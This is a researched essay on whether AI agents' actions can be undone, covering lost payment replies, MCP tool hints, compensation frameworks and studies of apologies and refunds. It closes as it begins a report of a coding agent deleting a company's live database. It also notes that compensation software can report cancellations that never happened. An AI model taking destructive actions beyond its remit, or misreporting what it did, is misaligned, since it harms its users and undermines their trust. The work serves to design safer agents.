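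The agents also rarely had to undo their own bad decisions. In the group booking, the first two flights were correct, and the agent had to cancel them only because the researchers had made the third fail. An agent that books the wrong week gets no failure to alert it. Mohammadi and colleagues came closest to testing this problem, with 22 attempts that worked technically but had an invalid result. Atomix made all 22 final. When the researchers added a check for the invalid results, all 22 were rejected.

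A more realistic experiment would let an agent finish booking a trip for the wrong week and have the customer complain the next day. The researchers could measure how much money the agent recovered and how many messages it corrected, and compare this with the burden of asking the customer to confirm the dates before booking.

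## What a tool interface must reveal before an action can be undone

In those experiments, researchers gave the agents cancellation tools that mostly worked. But an agent that discovers a hotel's booking tool through MCP has only the tool's name, its inputs and whatever description the owner provided. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) asked what a tool would have to reveal before software could reliably clean up after it. They describe eight anomalies, which are ways a task can leave the outside world in the wrong state even if the agent's plan was sensible.

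The list comes from reasoning about possible sequences of events, not from tests with agents. It leaves out bad plans, such as booking a trip for the wrong week. A more informative tool couldn't detect that mistake, but it could make the trip easier to cancel once the traveller notices.

### Paying a bill without getting a reply

Suppose an agent submits a 200-euro payment and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The agent's software cannot determine from the missing reply whether the payment went through. The software could continue in four ways.

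| What the agent does | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays again | The supplier gets 400 euros for a 200-euro bill | The supplier gets 200 euros, as intended |
| Assumes success and finishes the task | The supplier has its 200 euros | The bill stays unpaid, and the agent reports that it has paid |
| Gives up on the purchase and obtains a refund | The supplier returns the 200 euros | The supplier returns 200 euros it never received |
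| Gives up without a refund | The supplier keeps 200 euros for an abandoned purchase | Nobody owes anything |

Trofimov and Novikov call the errors in the first three rows a duplicated effect, a missing effect and an orphaned compensation. The software can't tell the two situations apart, so it will do the same thing in both, whatever rule it follows. Each of the four responses is wrong in one of them. A more capable model has the same problem, since the missing information is in the payment service. The agent can also wait, but then the bill stays open.

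An agent may still be able to make a sensible guess about whether to pay again after a lost reply. Suppose recovering a duplicate payment costs 10 euros in staff time and an unpaid bill leads to a late fee of 50 euros. If 90% of lost replies follow a successful payment, paying again costs 9 euros on average and assuming success costs 5. If only half do, the costs are 5 and 25 euros. Paying again is cheaper when the percentage is below about 83%. A company that pays thousands of bills through the same service could measure this percentage, but an agent using the service for the first time can't.

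Trofimov and Novikov want a guarantee, so they count a blind refund as an error even when it happens to be correct. In two-phase commit, a participant that loses contact can run a recovery procedure and find out what the others decided. An outside payment service has no such arrangement with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the service provides a way to resolve it. The service could do this in several ways:

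- It could accept an idempotency key and answer a repeated request with the original result.
- It could let the agent look up the status of a payment.
- It could record an acknowledgment that the agent can still retrieve after a crash.
- It could offer a refund tool that first checks whether the payment took place.

An idempotency key alone may not be enough. If the service replies only that the request is a duplicate, the agent can rule out a double payment but can't determine whether the first attempt succeeded.

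Duplicate detection assumes that a repeated request matches the original. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that an agent restored to an earlier state may send a slightly different request, which the service then treats as new. It is therefore safer for the software around the model to create the key that identifies the request and save that key outside the restored state. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that marks a payment interrupted by a crash as unknown and doesn't blindly resend it.

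### Effects that come too early or last too long

Three more anomalies can occur even when every reply arrives. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has lost 900 euros and has no trip. This loss is an example of residue, as is the fourth row of the payment table.

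A price quote might have saved the 900 euros, but no cancellation tool would have. If both sellers had offered binding quotes, the software could have added them up before paying for anything. A hold that expires automatically would also have worked. So a tool that can't undo an action may still be safe if it lets the agent find out the consequences before acting.

An effect can also be premature. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a job offer while approval is pending, and the employer then decides against hiring. Holding the letter back, as Atomix does with emails, would prevent this. A system that is designed only to clean up afterwards may act early on purpose, so Trofimov and Novikov count a premature effect as an error only in systems that guarantee it won't happen.

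In the third of these anomalies, one part of a task relies on another that later disappears. For example, one agent tentatively reserves a meeting room, and another sends invitations that name it. The first agent then abandons its plan and releases the room. Its compensating action has worked, but the guests will still go to the wrong place. To prevent this, the software has to track that the invitations depend on the reservation, and it needs a stable identifier for the reservation to do so.

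Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studied a similar problem among agents that share a memory. In each of 120 live sessions, a supervisor withdrew a plan and Khan's software stopped the other agents from building on it. This is encouraging for information that one system controls, but the method could cover hotel reservations only if the hotel's booking system supplied the same kind of connections.

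### Other agents and outsiders

The last two anomalies involve someone outside the task. Suppose a caterer has an order for 20 meals. One agent asks the caterer to double the order, and another asks it to add 10 meals. The caterer will cook 50 meals if the request to double arrives first and 60 if it arrives second. Both agents receive a confirmation, and neither knows about the other.

Unlike two additions, a doubling and an addition give different results depending on which comes first, so an agent can't avoid the problem just by following rules about its own requests. The caterer would have to publish which changes are safe to combine, or a go-between would have to put all the changes in order.

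The final anomaly, which Trofimov and Novikov call phantom compensation, occurs when the agent undoes an action after an outsider has reacted to it. In their example, the agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it.

### What a framework can't promise

Trofimov and Novikov draw four limits from these cases. The limits apply to any framework that can only send requests to a tool and read the replies. They argue for the limits informally and leave formal proofs to later work.

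As the payment example shows, a framework can guarantee that every task finishes only by risking one of the errors in the table. When no response arrives, it can wait, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished, or act on a guess about the outcome.

A framework also can't promise to repair every conflict between irreversible actions. If the caterer hasn't started cooking, software can cancel both changes and resubmit them in the intended order. Once the food is cooked, that may be impossible. The alternative is to put the requests in order before sending them, as CoAgent does with irreversible actions.

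A framework also cannot guarantee that several irreversible actions on different services either all happen or none do. Suppose an agent has to accept an office lease from one landlord and give notice to another. It prepares both messages before sending either, then accepts the lease first. If the computer crashes before the notice goes out, or the other landlord's system permanently rejects it, the company may end up with two offices. Sending the notice first could leave it with none. The agent can shorten the gap by sending the messages close together, but eliminating it would require something like two-phase commit, with both landlords' systems taking part.

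The remaining limit is that compensation can't reach an outsider's reaction.

### When the supplier has already acted

Suppose an agent offers to buy 500 chairs from a supplier for 40 euros each. The supplier spends 6,000 euros on timber and turns away another customer to make room for the job. Two hours later, the agent learns that its company needs only 50 and withdraws the offer. The supplier's system marks the offer as withdrawn, and the agent's log records the compensating action as successful. But the supplier still has the timber, and the other customer has gone elsewhere.

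The agent's software can't compensate for the timber purchase because it didn't make that purchase. Its log has no entry for the timber, and the supplier may never mention it. This is worse than the mistaken bank credit, where the bank could at least see the negative balance in its own records, and worse than the invitations to the wrong room, which the agents sent themselves and could follow with a correction.

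Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only dependable protection is to control when outsiders can see the offer. The company could delay the offer for an hour, but in this example no one would have noticed the mistake in time. It could also send a provisional offer that becomes binding on Friday, and a supplier that understood the arrangement would wait until then to buy timber. But the supplier would lose a few days and might charge more for that.

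The customer whom the supplier turned away is harder to help, because they have no relationship with the agent or its company and a rule about provisional offers wouldn't apply to them.

Delaying isn't always possible. If the agent is negotiating, it has to make an offer to learn what the supplier will accept. Trofimov and Novikov accept that in such cases the best a system can do is act and clean up what it can. The company could offer to pay for the timber, but someone would have to find out about it and agree on an amount. If an offer is large enough for a supplier to start spending money, it makes sense to have a person check the quantity before the agent sends it. (Whether an apology would also help is a question for studies with people.)

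Trofimov and Novikov compared the stated coverage of six recent agent systems without testing them. None addressed all eight anomalies, and none controlled outsiders' reactions. Atomix covered the most anomalies, while RAC covered only residue, and only partly. These systems mostly keep private records of which tools they can repeat, hold back or reverse, so a developer who moves to another framework has to provide that information again.

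### What 98,291 tools declare

A shared standard would let the owner of a tool provide this information once. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let owners add four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads information, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. According to the protocol, developers should not trust these hints unless they trust the server, because an owner could label a tool read-only even though it deletes files.

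Even accurate hints cover little of what an agent needs to know. The table applies Trofimov and Novikov's analysis to a hotel booking.

| What the agent needs to find out | Standard MCP hint |
| --- | --- |
| Whether repeating a request could book a second room | A yes-or-no hint, but no idempotency key |
| Whether an earlier request went through | None |
| Which tool cancels the booking, by what deadline and for what fee | None |
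| Whether the hotel can hold the room before payment | None |
| Which other actions depend on this booking | None |
| Which changes by other agents would conflict with it | None; one hint shows only that the tool deals with the outside world |
| Who will see the booking, and when | None |

A hotel can put some of this information in its tool's description or in the inputs the tool accepts. But each hotel may do so differently, so the agent has to interpret each description separately.

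To see how owners use the hints, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out 9,454 that had no remote address, because examining those would have meant running other people's software. Of the other 9,234, only 4,838 returned any tools, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. Their census covers about a quarter of the registered servers, with 98,291 tools between them. They read the tool listings but didn't call any of the tools.

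One publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of those tools, or 45.0%. Each had all four hints filled in, which makes the hints look more common than they are among other publishers.

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without that publisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A destructiveness hint that applies, because the tool isn't labelled read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
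| A label of destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 3.1% amounts to about 3,000 tools. An agent can't necessarily undo what the other 97% do, since many of them have no label and the label doesn't show whether an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones and advises owners to mark additive tools as non-destructive. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so an owner who follows this advice would mark the email tool as non-destructive, even though nobody can unsend the message. Moving a file to a recycle bin might count as destructive, but restoring it takes a few seconds. Software that used this label to decide which actions to hold back could let the email through and block the file move.

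Missing hints cause another problem, because the standard assumes that an unlabelled tool may be destructive and unsafe to repeat. Software that followed this strictly would ask for permission before using any of the 26.0% of tools without hints, even one that only looks up the weather. Users would soon tire of this, and Model Context Protocol reports that applications vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The present hints are therefore a poor way to decide which actions need approval and which the agent can safely undo later.

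The census can't show how tools behave, and a hotel may well prevent duplicate bookings without mentioning it. It also counts an unused tool the same as one that handles thousands of bookings a day, and tools on the servers that Trofimov and Novikov couldn't reach may be labeled differently. But the standard itself has no compensation field, so a better sample wouldn't change that finding.

### The revision that followed a day later

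MCP's maintainers released a new version of the standard on 28 July 2026, one day after the census. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no field for compensation and no new hint about reversibility. In the official Python code, documented in Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a tool call includes the tool's name and inputs but no idempotency key.

The new version makes unknown outcomes harder to resolve in one respect. An agent's software could previously reconnect after a broken connection and collect the reply it had missed. The maintainers removed this feature, so the software must now send a new request with a new request number. This is harmless when the agent is looking up fares, but it brings back the risk of paying the 200-euro bill twice unless the payment tool accepts an idempotency key as an ordinary input.

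MCP has an optional extension, Tasks, for long jobs. The server gives the agent's software a reference number, which it can use to check on the job even if a later reply gets lost. But as Trofimov and Novikov point out about an earlier version of Tasks, the reply containing the reference number can also get lost, leaving the software without the number it needs to check on the job. Cancelling a task asks the server to stop working on it but doesn't reverse what the server has already done.

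The new version does improve approval in advance. A server can now pause a call to ask for more information, such as a confirmation, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) quotes an executive at the database company Supabase who expects to use this to confirm the cost of a new project or a command that would delete data. A hotel could use it to warn a traveller that a room is non-refundable. The hotel knows its own terms, so its question would probably be more useful than a general request to approve a tool call.

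Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a discussion group in April 2026 to consider, among other things, draft proposals for checks before a call and whether hints should be able to change between calls. Changeable hints would suit a hotel that sells both refundable and non-refundable rooms through one tool. *Deep Dive* (2026), from the software company MCPProxy, reports a proposal for a "reversibleHint". This would fix the confusion between destructive and irreversible actions, but a yes-or-no hint still wouldn't identify the cancellation tool, the deadline or the fee.

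### Naming the compensating action

RAC adds a field naming the tool that reverses an action, which is more specific than any of these hints. But this wouldn't resolve the unknown payment, because an agent that knows how to request a refund still doesn't know whether to request one. Trofimov and Novikov classify RAC as not addressing unknown outcomes because it uses no idempotency keys.

MCP already lets owners add their own fields, but ordinary applications ignore fields they don't recognise. RAC's field would therefore help only agents whose developers chose to support it, unless it became part of the standard.

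It may be difficult for a tool interface to guarantee that an action can be undone. MCP's maintainers ask whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract, and they want contracts enforced elsewhere, for example by the software that runs the tool. A field that names a cancellation tool is a useful hint because it helps the agent find that tool. But an agent that spends 300 euros on a hotel booking because of that field is treating it as a promise that the hotel will cancel.

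### Looking for evidence before acting

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works with whatever the service already offers. The software lists every situation consistent with the replies so far, then rules out any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in even one of them, however unlikely. It chooses from the remaining actions, which may include looking something up, waiting, retrying with a valid key, continuing with other steps, compensating or handing the task to a person.

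The interface must state time limits, because a lookup made too early can be misleading. Suppose a hotel guarantees that every request either takes effect within 10 minutes or never does, and that new bookings appear in its records within another 5 minutes. An agent sends a request at 12:00 and gets no reply. If it checks at 12:05 and finds no booking, the request may still be on its way. If there is still no booking at 12:16, the agent can safely book again. Without the 10-minute guarantee, the agent could never tell from an empty record whether it was safe to book again.

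Zhu and colleagues tested the method in simulated tasks with two language models, which received the available evidence either alone or with the planner's recommendation for the next step. The same safety check blocked harmful actions in both conditions. The models reached a verified safe completion in 30 of 58 runs with recommendations and 9 of 58 without them.

The elaborate planning may be unnecessary, though. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. The benefit may come mainly from giving a model a specific next step. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether recommendations from simple rules would have worked as well.

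The researchers had also given the planner a list of the possible failures and delays, which it wouldn't have with a real hotel. Even so, 28 of the 58 runs with recommendations ended without a verified completion. Zhu and colleagues accept that some tasks will stay unresolved because the service provides no trustworthy way to find out what happened.

### One identifier for the whole trip

Changing the services themselves would go further. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes giving each task an identifier that the agent's software sends to every service it uses. In the invented trip, the airline and the hotel would store the trip's identifier with their bookings. When the agent couldn't find a car, its software would ask each company to reverse everything under that identifier. The software wouldn't need to search the log for confirmation numbers, and it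 could cancel a booking even if the confirmation had never arrived.

Identifiers could also contain smaller ones, so if a second agent handled only the hotel, the software could reverse that agent's work and keep the flight. Mraz and colleagues would also generate idempotency keys from the identifier, and after a crash they would replay the model's recorded outputs instead of asking the model again. This would avoid the slightly different requests that defeat duplicate detection.

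They also want services to offer several other features:

- Bookings would be provisional until the agent confirmed them, or would come with a compensating action.
- An agent could attach conditions to a request, such as booking a room only if the price is still 300 euros.
- Every operation would declare whether it only reads, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it is reversible, and would name its inverse.
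- Agents could try out changes on separate copies of a service's data and merge them later.

This is a proposal that Mraz and colleagues didn't build or test with outside services. Their experiments used coding tasks and showed that agents working in parallel can interfere with each other. That supports the need for coordination but not the claim that airlines and hotels could provide it this way.

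Sellers may also have reasons to refuse. Suppose 20 travellers each have an agent that provisionally books one room at each of five hotels while it compares them. The hotels are holding 100 rooms for 20 guests and can't sell the other 80 until the agents release them. A short time limit would reduce the hotels' losses, but Mraz and colleagues note that an agent's task can last for hours, and leave open how long a service should wait. A hotel could charge for holding the room, but then the traveller would lose money on every hotel the agent rejected.

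## Studies of refunds, apologies and deleted messages

If an agent books the wrong week for a traveller and every seller gives a full refund, the traveller has still lost an evening to sorting it out and might never use the agent again. Studies with people suggest that money repairs part of this damage, that an apology alone repairs very little, and that trust recovers much less well after a lie. Nearly all of these studies concern mistakes by people or companies, so their findings may not apply to agents.

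### Coupons and apologies after late rides

Uber shows riders an estimated arrival time before they book. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested what the company could do for riders who arrived much later than estimated. In 2017 they ran an experiment with 1.5 million riders in six of Uber's largest markets. Each rider had taken a trip among the latest 5% in their city, which generally meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes late.

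An hour after the trip, most of these riders received an email. Some emails only acknowledged that the trip had taken too long, some admitted that the poor estimate was Uber's fault, and some said that the company was working hard to do better. Half of the groups received a $5 coupon for a future trip, including one group that got no apology. A control group got neither. The researchers then tracked everyone's spending for 84 days. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, though under their contract nobody reviewed the paper before its release.

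The table shows how each group's spending compared with the control group's, after subtracting the value of any coupons used.

| Email | First 7 days | First 84 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgement | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Commitment to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Acknowledgement and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
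| Commitment and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The margins of error are between 1 and 1.6 percentage points, so many of these figures are compatible with no effect. The clearest results are the first-week gains from three of the four emails with a coupon. Adding an apology to the coupon made no noticeable difference. Halperin and colleagues also pooled the three apologies without a coupon and found that these emails had slightly reduced spending by day 84.

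Even the coupon recovered only part of the lost spending. In a separate analysis, the researchers found that riders who had very late trips went on to spend 5% to 10% less than similar riders who had made the same trip on time. If the two estimates are comparable, the coupon's 1.5% gain recovered between 15% and 30% of that loss. The coupon was still worth sending, because the gain is net of its cost to Uber.

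The apologies may have had little effect partly because few people read them. Only about 30% of recipients opened the emails, although the subject lines hinted at the apology and highlighted any coupon. The effect on riders who did read an apology, whether positive or negative, could have been larger than the average.

Some riders had a second or third late trip, and the researchers tested whether to apologise again. A second apology with a coupon did no better than sending nothing. Riders who received a third apology spent less than riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers hear an apology as a promise to improve, and resent it when the company breaks that promise. An agent that apologises automatically after every mistake could cause the same resentment.

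The timing of the money seems to matter too. In another experiment, Uber sent 5-dollar coupons at random times, and these lowered net spending by about 8%. The comparison is rough, because riders could use the random coupons several times in a week, which cost Uber more. But Via, a competitor that specialises in shared rides, independently found a similar pattern. A 5-dollar credit increased spending when it followed a bad ride but not when it came at a random time, and an apology without money had no significant effect. The credit worked after late pickups but not after late arrivals, perhaps because people who share a car expect detours.

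An apology sometimes works better than money. Halperin and colleagues discuss a 2010 study by Abeler and others of sellers who had received poor ratings on an auction website. An apology persuaded more customers to change their rating than an offer of money did. The sellers had offered the money in exchange for a better rating, so it may have looked like a bribe. Changing a rating also costs the customer nothing, whereas taking another ride means relying on the company again.

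These figures all measure the business the company recovered. A rider who missed a flight because of a late trip may have kept using Uber for lack of a better option, and would count as a success even though the coupon did nothing about the missed flight.

### Satisfied customers who don't come back

Some marketing researchers have argued that a customer who gets an excellent remedy for a company's mistake may end up happier than if nothing had gone wrong. This is called the service recovery paradox. If it were common, it would be a strong argument for letting agents act freely and compensating generously afterwards.

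de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined the results of 21 studies that had tested the idea. Some of these studies compared customers who had experienced a failure and a very good remedy with customers who had experienced no failure. Others questioned the same customers before and after a failure or its remedy. The average correlation with satisfaction was 0.125 in favour of the paradox, based on 7,502 people. For the intention to buy again it was −0.072, which the researchers treat as no effect.

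These correlations are easier to judge when converted to the probability that a randomly chosen customer who had a failure and a remedy gives a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who had no failure. If failure and remedy made no difference overall, that probability would be 50%. The following figures treat every study as a comparison of two separate groups and assume that scores in both follow bell curves of equal width.

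| Score | Correlation | Chance that the customer with the failure and remedy scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 0.125 | 57% |
| Satisfaction, including one very large study | −0.135 | 42% |
| Intention to buy again | −0.072 | 46% |

The second row comes from a footnote. De Matos and colleagues left out a study with about 48,000 participants because it would have outweighed all the others, and they report that including it would have reversed the average. There is a case for leaving it out, since including it would have made the average mostly a measure of that one study. But a large sample isn't a flaw, and a finding that depends on excluding most of the available participants isn't secure.

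Most of the evidence on satisfaction also comes from people imagining a failure. Of the 18 results, 14 were from experiments in which participants read or acted out a scenario, and people may forgive an imagined failure more easily than a real one. Students showed a larger effect than other participants, though the difference could be due to chance.

Still, good remedies do work in some settings. In the four results from hotels the correlation was large, at 0.495, but it was almost zero in restaurants and slightly negative elsewhere. De Matos and colleagues suggest that hotel guests can't easily leave in the middle of a trip, so they ask for a remedy and often get one. *The impact of the recovery paradox on retailer‐customer relationships* (2009) describes two experiments in which students imagined a faulty product from a video shop. After a strong remedy, they were as satisfied with the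 shop as if nothing had gone wrong, and more satisfied with their relationship with it.

The conditions that favour the paradox are fairly narrow. Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007), in *The service recovery paradox*, had business students play customers and found the paradox most likely when the failure was minor, the company had never failed the customer before, and the company had little control over the cause. These conditions might all be met when an agent can't complete a booking because the car rental firm has no cars, and refunds everything at once. They aren't met when the agent books the wrong week, because that failure isn't minor and its cause was entirely within the agent's control.

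One possible reason satisfied customers don't return, according to de Matos and colleagues, is that people judge the remedy when asked how satisfied they are, but remember the original failure when deciding whether to buy again. Their paper also cites a study in which online shoppers tended not to return after a failure even if they were happy with the remedy, possibly because they could easily switch to another shop. A company that evaluates its refunds by asking customers whether they are satisfied with the remedy could therefore overestimate how much it has repaired.

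### Trust after a lie

Spending and satisfaction are indirect signs of trust. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured trust more directly, in a game that 262 people, almost all aged 19 to 22, played for money. In each of seven rounds, a player received 6 dollars and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the player passed it, the money tripled to 18 dollars, and the partner decided how much to give back. Passing made sense for a player who expected at least 9 dollars back, but not for one who expected nothing.

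The partner was invented, and the researchers had decided in advance that players would get back nothing in the first two rounds and 9 dollars in every later round. Half of the players also received false messages from the partner, who promised before the first round to return 12 dollars and wrote before the second that he or she would "really" do so this time. Before the third round, each player received an apology, a promise to return 9 dollars from then on, both, or neither.

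The table gives the estimated effect of each message on the share of players who passed their money, in percentage points. The first row compares players who had been lied to with players who hadn't, when neither group received an apology or a promise. The other rows compare players who got the message with similar players who didn't.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
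| Lies in rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

Both groups were equally wary right after the two bad rounds. As the partner began returning money, players who had only been short-changed regained their trust, but many who had been lied to did not, even though they saw the same behaviour. By the sixth round, the gap between the groups was 36 points.

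A promise worked very quickly if the partner hadn't lied before, but it mainly sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. After lies, a promise had much less effect at first. An apology on its own had no reliable effect in either case, which fits the results from Uber. The apology included no offer of repayment, so the experiment didn't test an apology with a refund.

The finding about lies matters because compensation software, such as Microsoft's toolkit, can report a cancellation that never happened. A traveller who reads "Your hotel has been cancelled" and is then charged for the room has both lost money and been misinformed. If people react to this as the players did, it would be better for an agent to say that the cancellation is unconfirmed. But the players believed a person had lied to them for money, whereas a traveller may see a false message from software as a malfunction.

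Trust may also recover less well outside this game, because players learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. They could see the partner improve without risking anything. Someone who stops using an agent after a bad booking doesn't see the good bookings it would have made next. A developer could imitate the game by letting the agent propose bookings for a while without making them, so the customer can check whether it gets the dates right.

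Schweitzer and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and others in which participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology worked better than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but worse when the accusation was dishonesty. A wrong booking looks more like incompetence, so on this evidence the agent's operator should apologize for it rather than deny it.

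### How much to pay back

In the invented trip from earlier, the hotel kept a 50-euro cancellation fee. The company running the agent could repay the traveller nothing, the 50 euros, or somewhat more for the trouble. *In money we trust?* (Desmet, De Cremer and van Dijk, 2011) studied whether the amount of compensation affects trust.

*Trust Repair and the Psychology of Financial Compensations*, a doctoral thesis, describes the researchers' four experiments on money that one person had divided unfairly. Suppose two people should share 10 euros equally, and one takes 8. Giving back 3 would leave each with 5, which the researchers call an exact compensation. Giving back 4 would leave the victim with 6, which counts as an overcompensation. The researchers looked at whether victims said they trusted the other person, whether they wanted to continue the relationship, and how they treated that person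 in a later trust game.

Desmet and colleagues found that overcompensation produced more trust than exact repayment when it was unclear whether the other person had meant to be unfair, but not when the bad intention was obvious. They found the same pattern with larger overcompensations in their fourth experiment.

In *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions*, Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk (2010) ran a trust game in which the wrongdoer compensated the victim either by choice or because a third party insisted. Larger payments increased trust only when the wrongdoer had chosen to make them.

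This suggests people treat a payment partly as evidence of the payer's character. An agent's mistakes are rarely malicious, which should make generous compensation more effective. But an automatic refund may be weak evidence of goodwill, particularly if a law or a card company requires it. A traveller might think better of an operator that offers 60 euros before any complaint than of one that pays the same amount after a dispute.

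Small payments could be enough in some cases. In a 2002 experiment by Bottom and others, discussed in the thesis, small and large compensations were equally good at getting people to cooperate again. Neither amount covered the victims' full loss, so the experiment couldn't show whether full repayment would have worked better.

If an operator repays the 50-euro fee to every traveller whose trip falls through, 1,000 failed trips cost it 50,000 euros. Paying each traveller an extra 10 euros raises this to 60,000. The extra payment may be worthwhile if it keeps customers. Asking travellers to confirm the dates would cost less for the mistakes that a confirmation can prevent, but it wouldn't help when no rental car is available.

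### Deleting and recalling messages

A refund gives customers something equal in value to what they lost. A message has no such equivalent, and the closest thing to undoing it is deleting it before others read or copy it.

Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Tweets Are Forever*, followed about 292,000 Twitter users for a week and collected 1.6 million posts that those users deleted. They could study the posts because they had saved copies before the deletions, and anyone else collecting public posts at the time could have done the same. Deleting a post removed it from Twitter, but the user had no way of knowing who still had a copy.

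Deletion also leaves traces on the service itself. *Forgetting in Social Media* (Mondal, Messias and colleagues, 2016) found that more than 28% of public tweets were no longer accessible six years later, because users had deleted them, closed their accounts or made the accounts private. But other people's replies usually remained, and the study showed that these could reveal a good deal about the missing posts. If someone deletes a post about losing a job, a friend's reply of "So sorry they let you go" still gives away the news. The person who deleted the post can't delete that reply, because it belongs to the friend.

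Email is harder to take back than a public post, because each recipient's mail provider holds its own copy. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message from colleagues in the same organisation, but not from people who use another mail provider. In the invented trip, a recall would not work if the travellers gave the agent their private addresses. Gmail's "Undo Send" works for any recipient because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending the message, which makes it a form of gating, like Atomix's email queue.

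Thirty seconds is enough time to notice a missing attachment or a wrong recipient, but not to discover that an agent has booked the wrong week, unless someone is watching. An agent's operator could choose a longer delay for messages that aren't urgent. An agent that works overnight, for example, could hold its messages until nine in the morning and show them to the user beforehand.

### Corrections and the decisions people have already made

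Psychologists have found that a false message can still influence people who have read and accepted a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure this remaining influence. On average, the false information still had a very small effect after correction, with a correlation of −0.05.

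This is encouraging for compensation because it suggests that most people who read "The trip is off; please ignore my earlier email" will believe it. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error and gave a coherent account. They worked less well after a delay or when people had encountered the false claim several times. So the correction should come quickly, from the same address as the mistaken email, and explain what happened.

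A bigger problem may be getting people to read the correction at all. Suppose a shop's agent emails customers the wrong date for a sale, and 300 of them read it. If only 30% of them open the correction, as with Uber's apologies, 210 people will still have the wrong date. The true number might be lower, because people who opened the first email are probably more likely than average to open the second. But the agent can't easily find out who missed the correction.

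People may also act on a message before it is corrected. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes. The agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

Judged by the share index, this was close to a perfect compensation, since the false report had almost no lasting effect on prices. But an investor who sold 100,000 dollars' worth of shares for 99,000 at the bottom would have had to pay 100,000 to buy them back after learning the truth. The investor would have lost 1,000 dollars to whoever bought the shares. The index doesn't show this loss because it records the price, not who owned the shares when it changed.

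No correction could reverse the investor's decision to sell, or a traveller's decision to turn down plans after reading the agent's itinerary. To repair that kind of harm, someone has to find the people who acted on the mistake and compensate them individually.

### When software makes the mistake

The riders in the Uber experiment were dealing with a well-known company, and the players in the trust game thought they were dealing with a person. Many of the findings depend on what people believed about the other side's intentions. People may forgive AI agents more readily, because software has no obvious motive to cheat, or less readily, because they expect a computer to get dates right.

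In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work alongside a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored participants' belief that the robot was trustworthy after repeated mistakes, and denials worked worst. The robot offered only words, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a machine whose operator also paid them back.

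The findings on deletion and recall should apply to agents more easily. A copy of a post survives whether a person or an agent wrote the original, and Outlook's limits on recall are the same for both. The investor's loss would have been the same if a faulty agent, not a hacker, had posted the false report. Findings about corrections are less certain to apply, because readers who learn that an agent sent the first message may doubt the correction too.

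Promises are probably the hardest to transfer to agents. In the trust game, a promise restored trust faster than anything else, but it came from someone who could decide to behave differently. An agent that writes "I won't make this mistake again" may keep no record of the conversation, and the same model may later make the same mistake for another customer. Uber's results suggest that customers would punish this after a few repetitions. The operator can make a more credible promise by changing the software and telling customers about the change. For example, the agent could always show the traveller the dates before paying for a non-refundable room.

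## Cases in which people tried to undo what an AI agent did

In two widely reported cases, an AI agent deleted a company's database, and the company recovered its data from a copy the agent hadn't destroyed. False statements by agents have been harder to undo because a correction doesn't reach everyone who believed them. The disclosure of a private file can't be reversed at all. Even the successful recoveries left some harm, partly to people who had never chosen to use an agent.

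### PocketOS and the three-month-old backup

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

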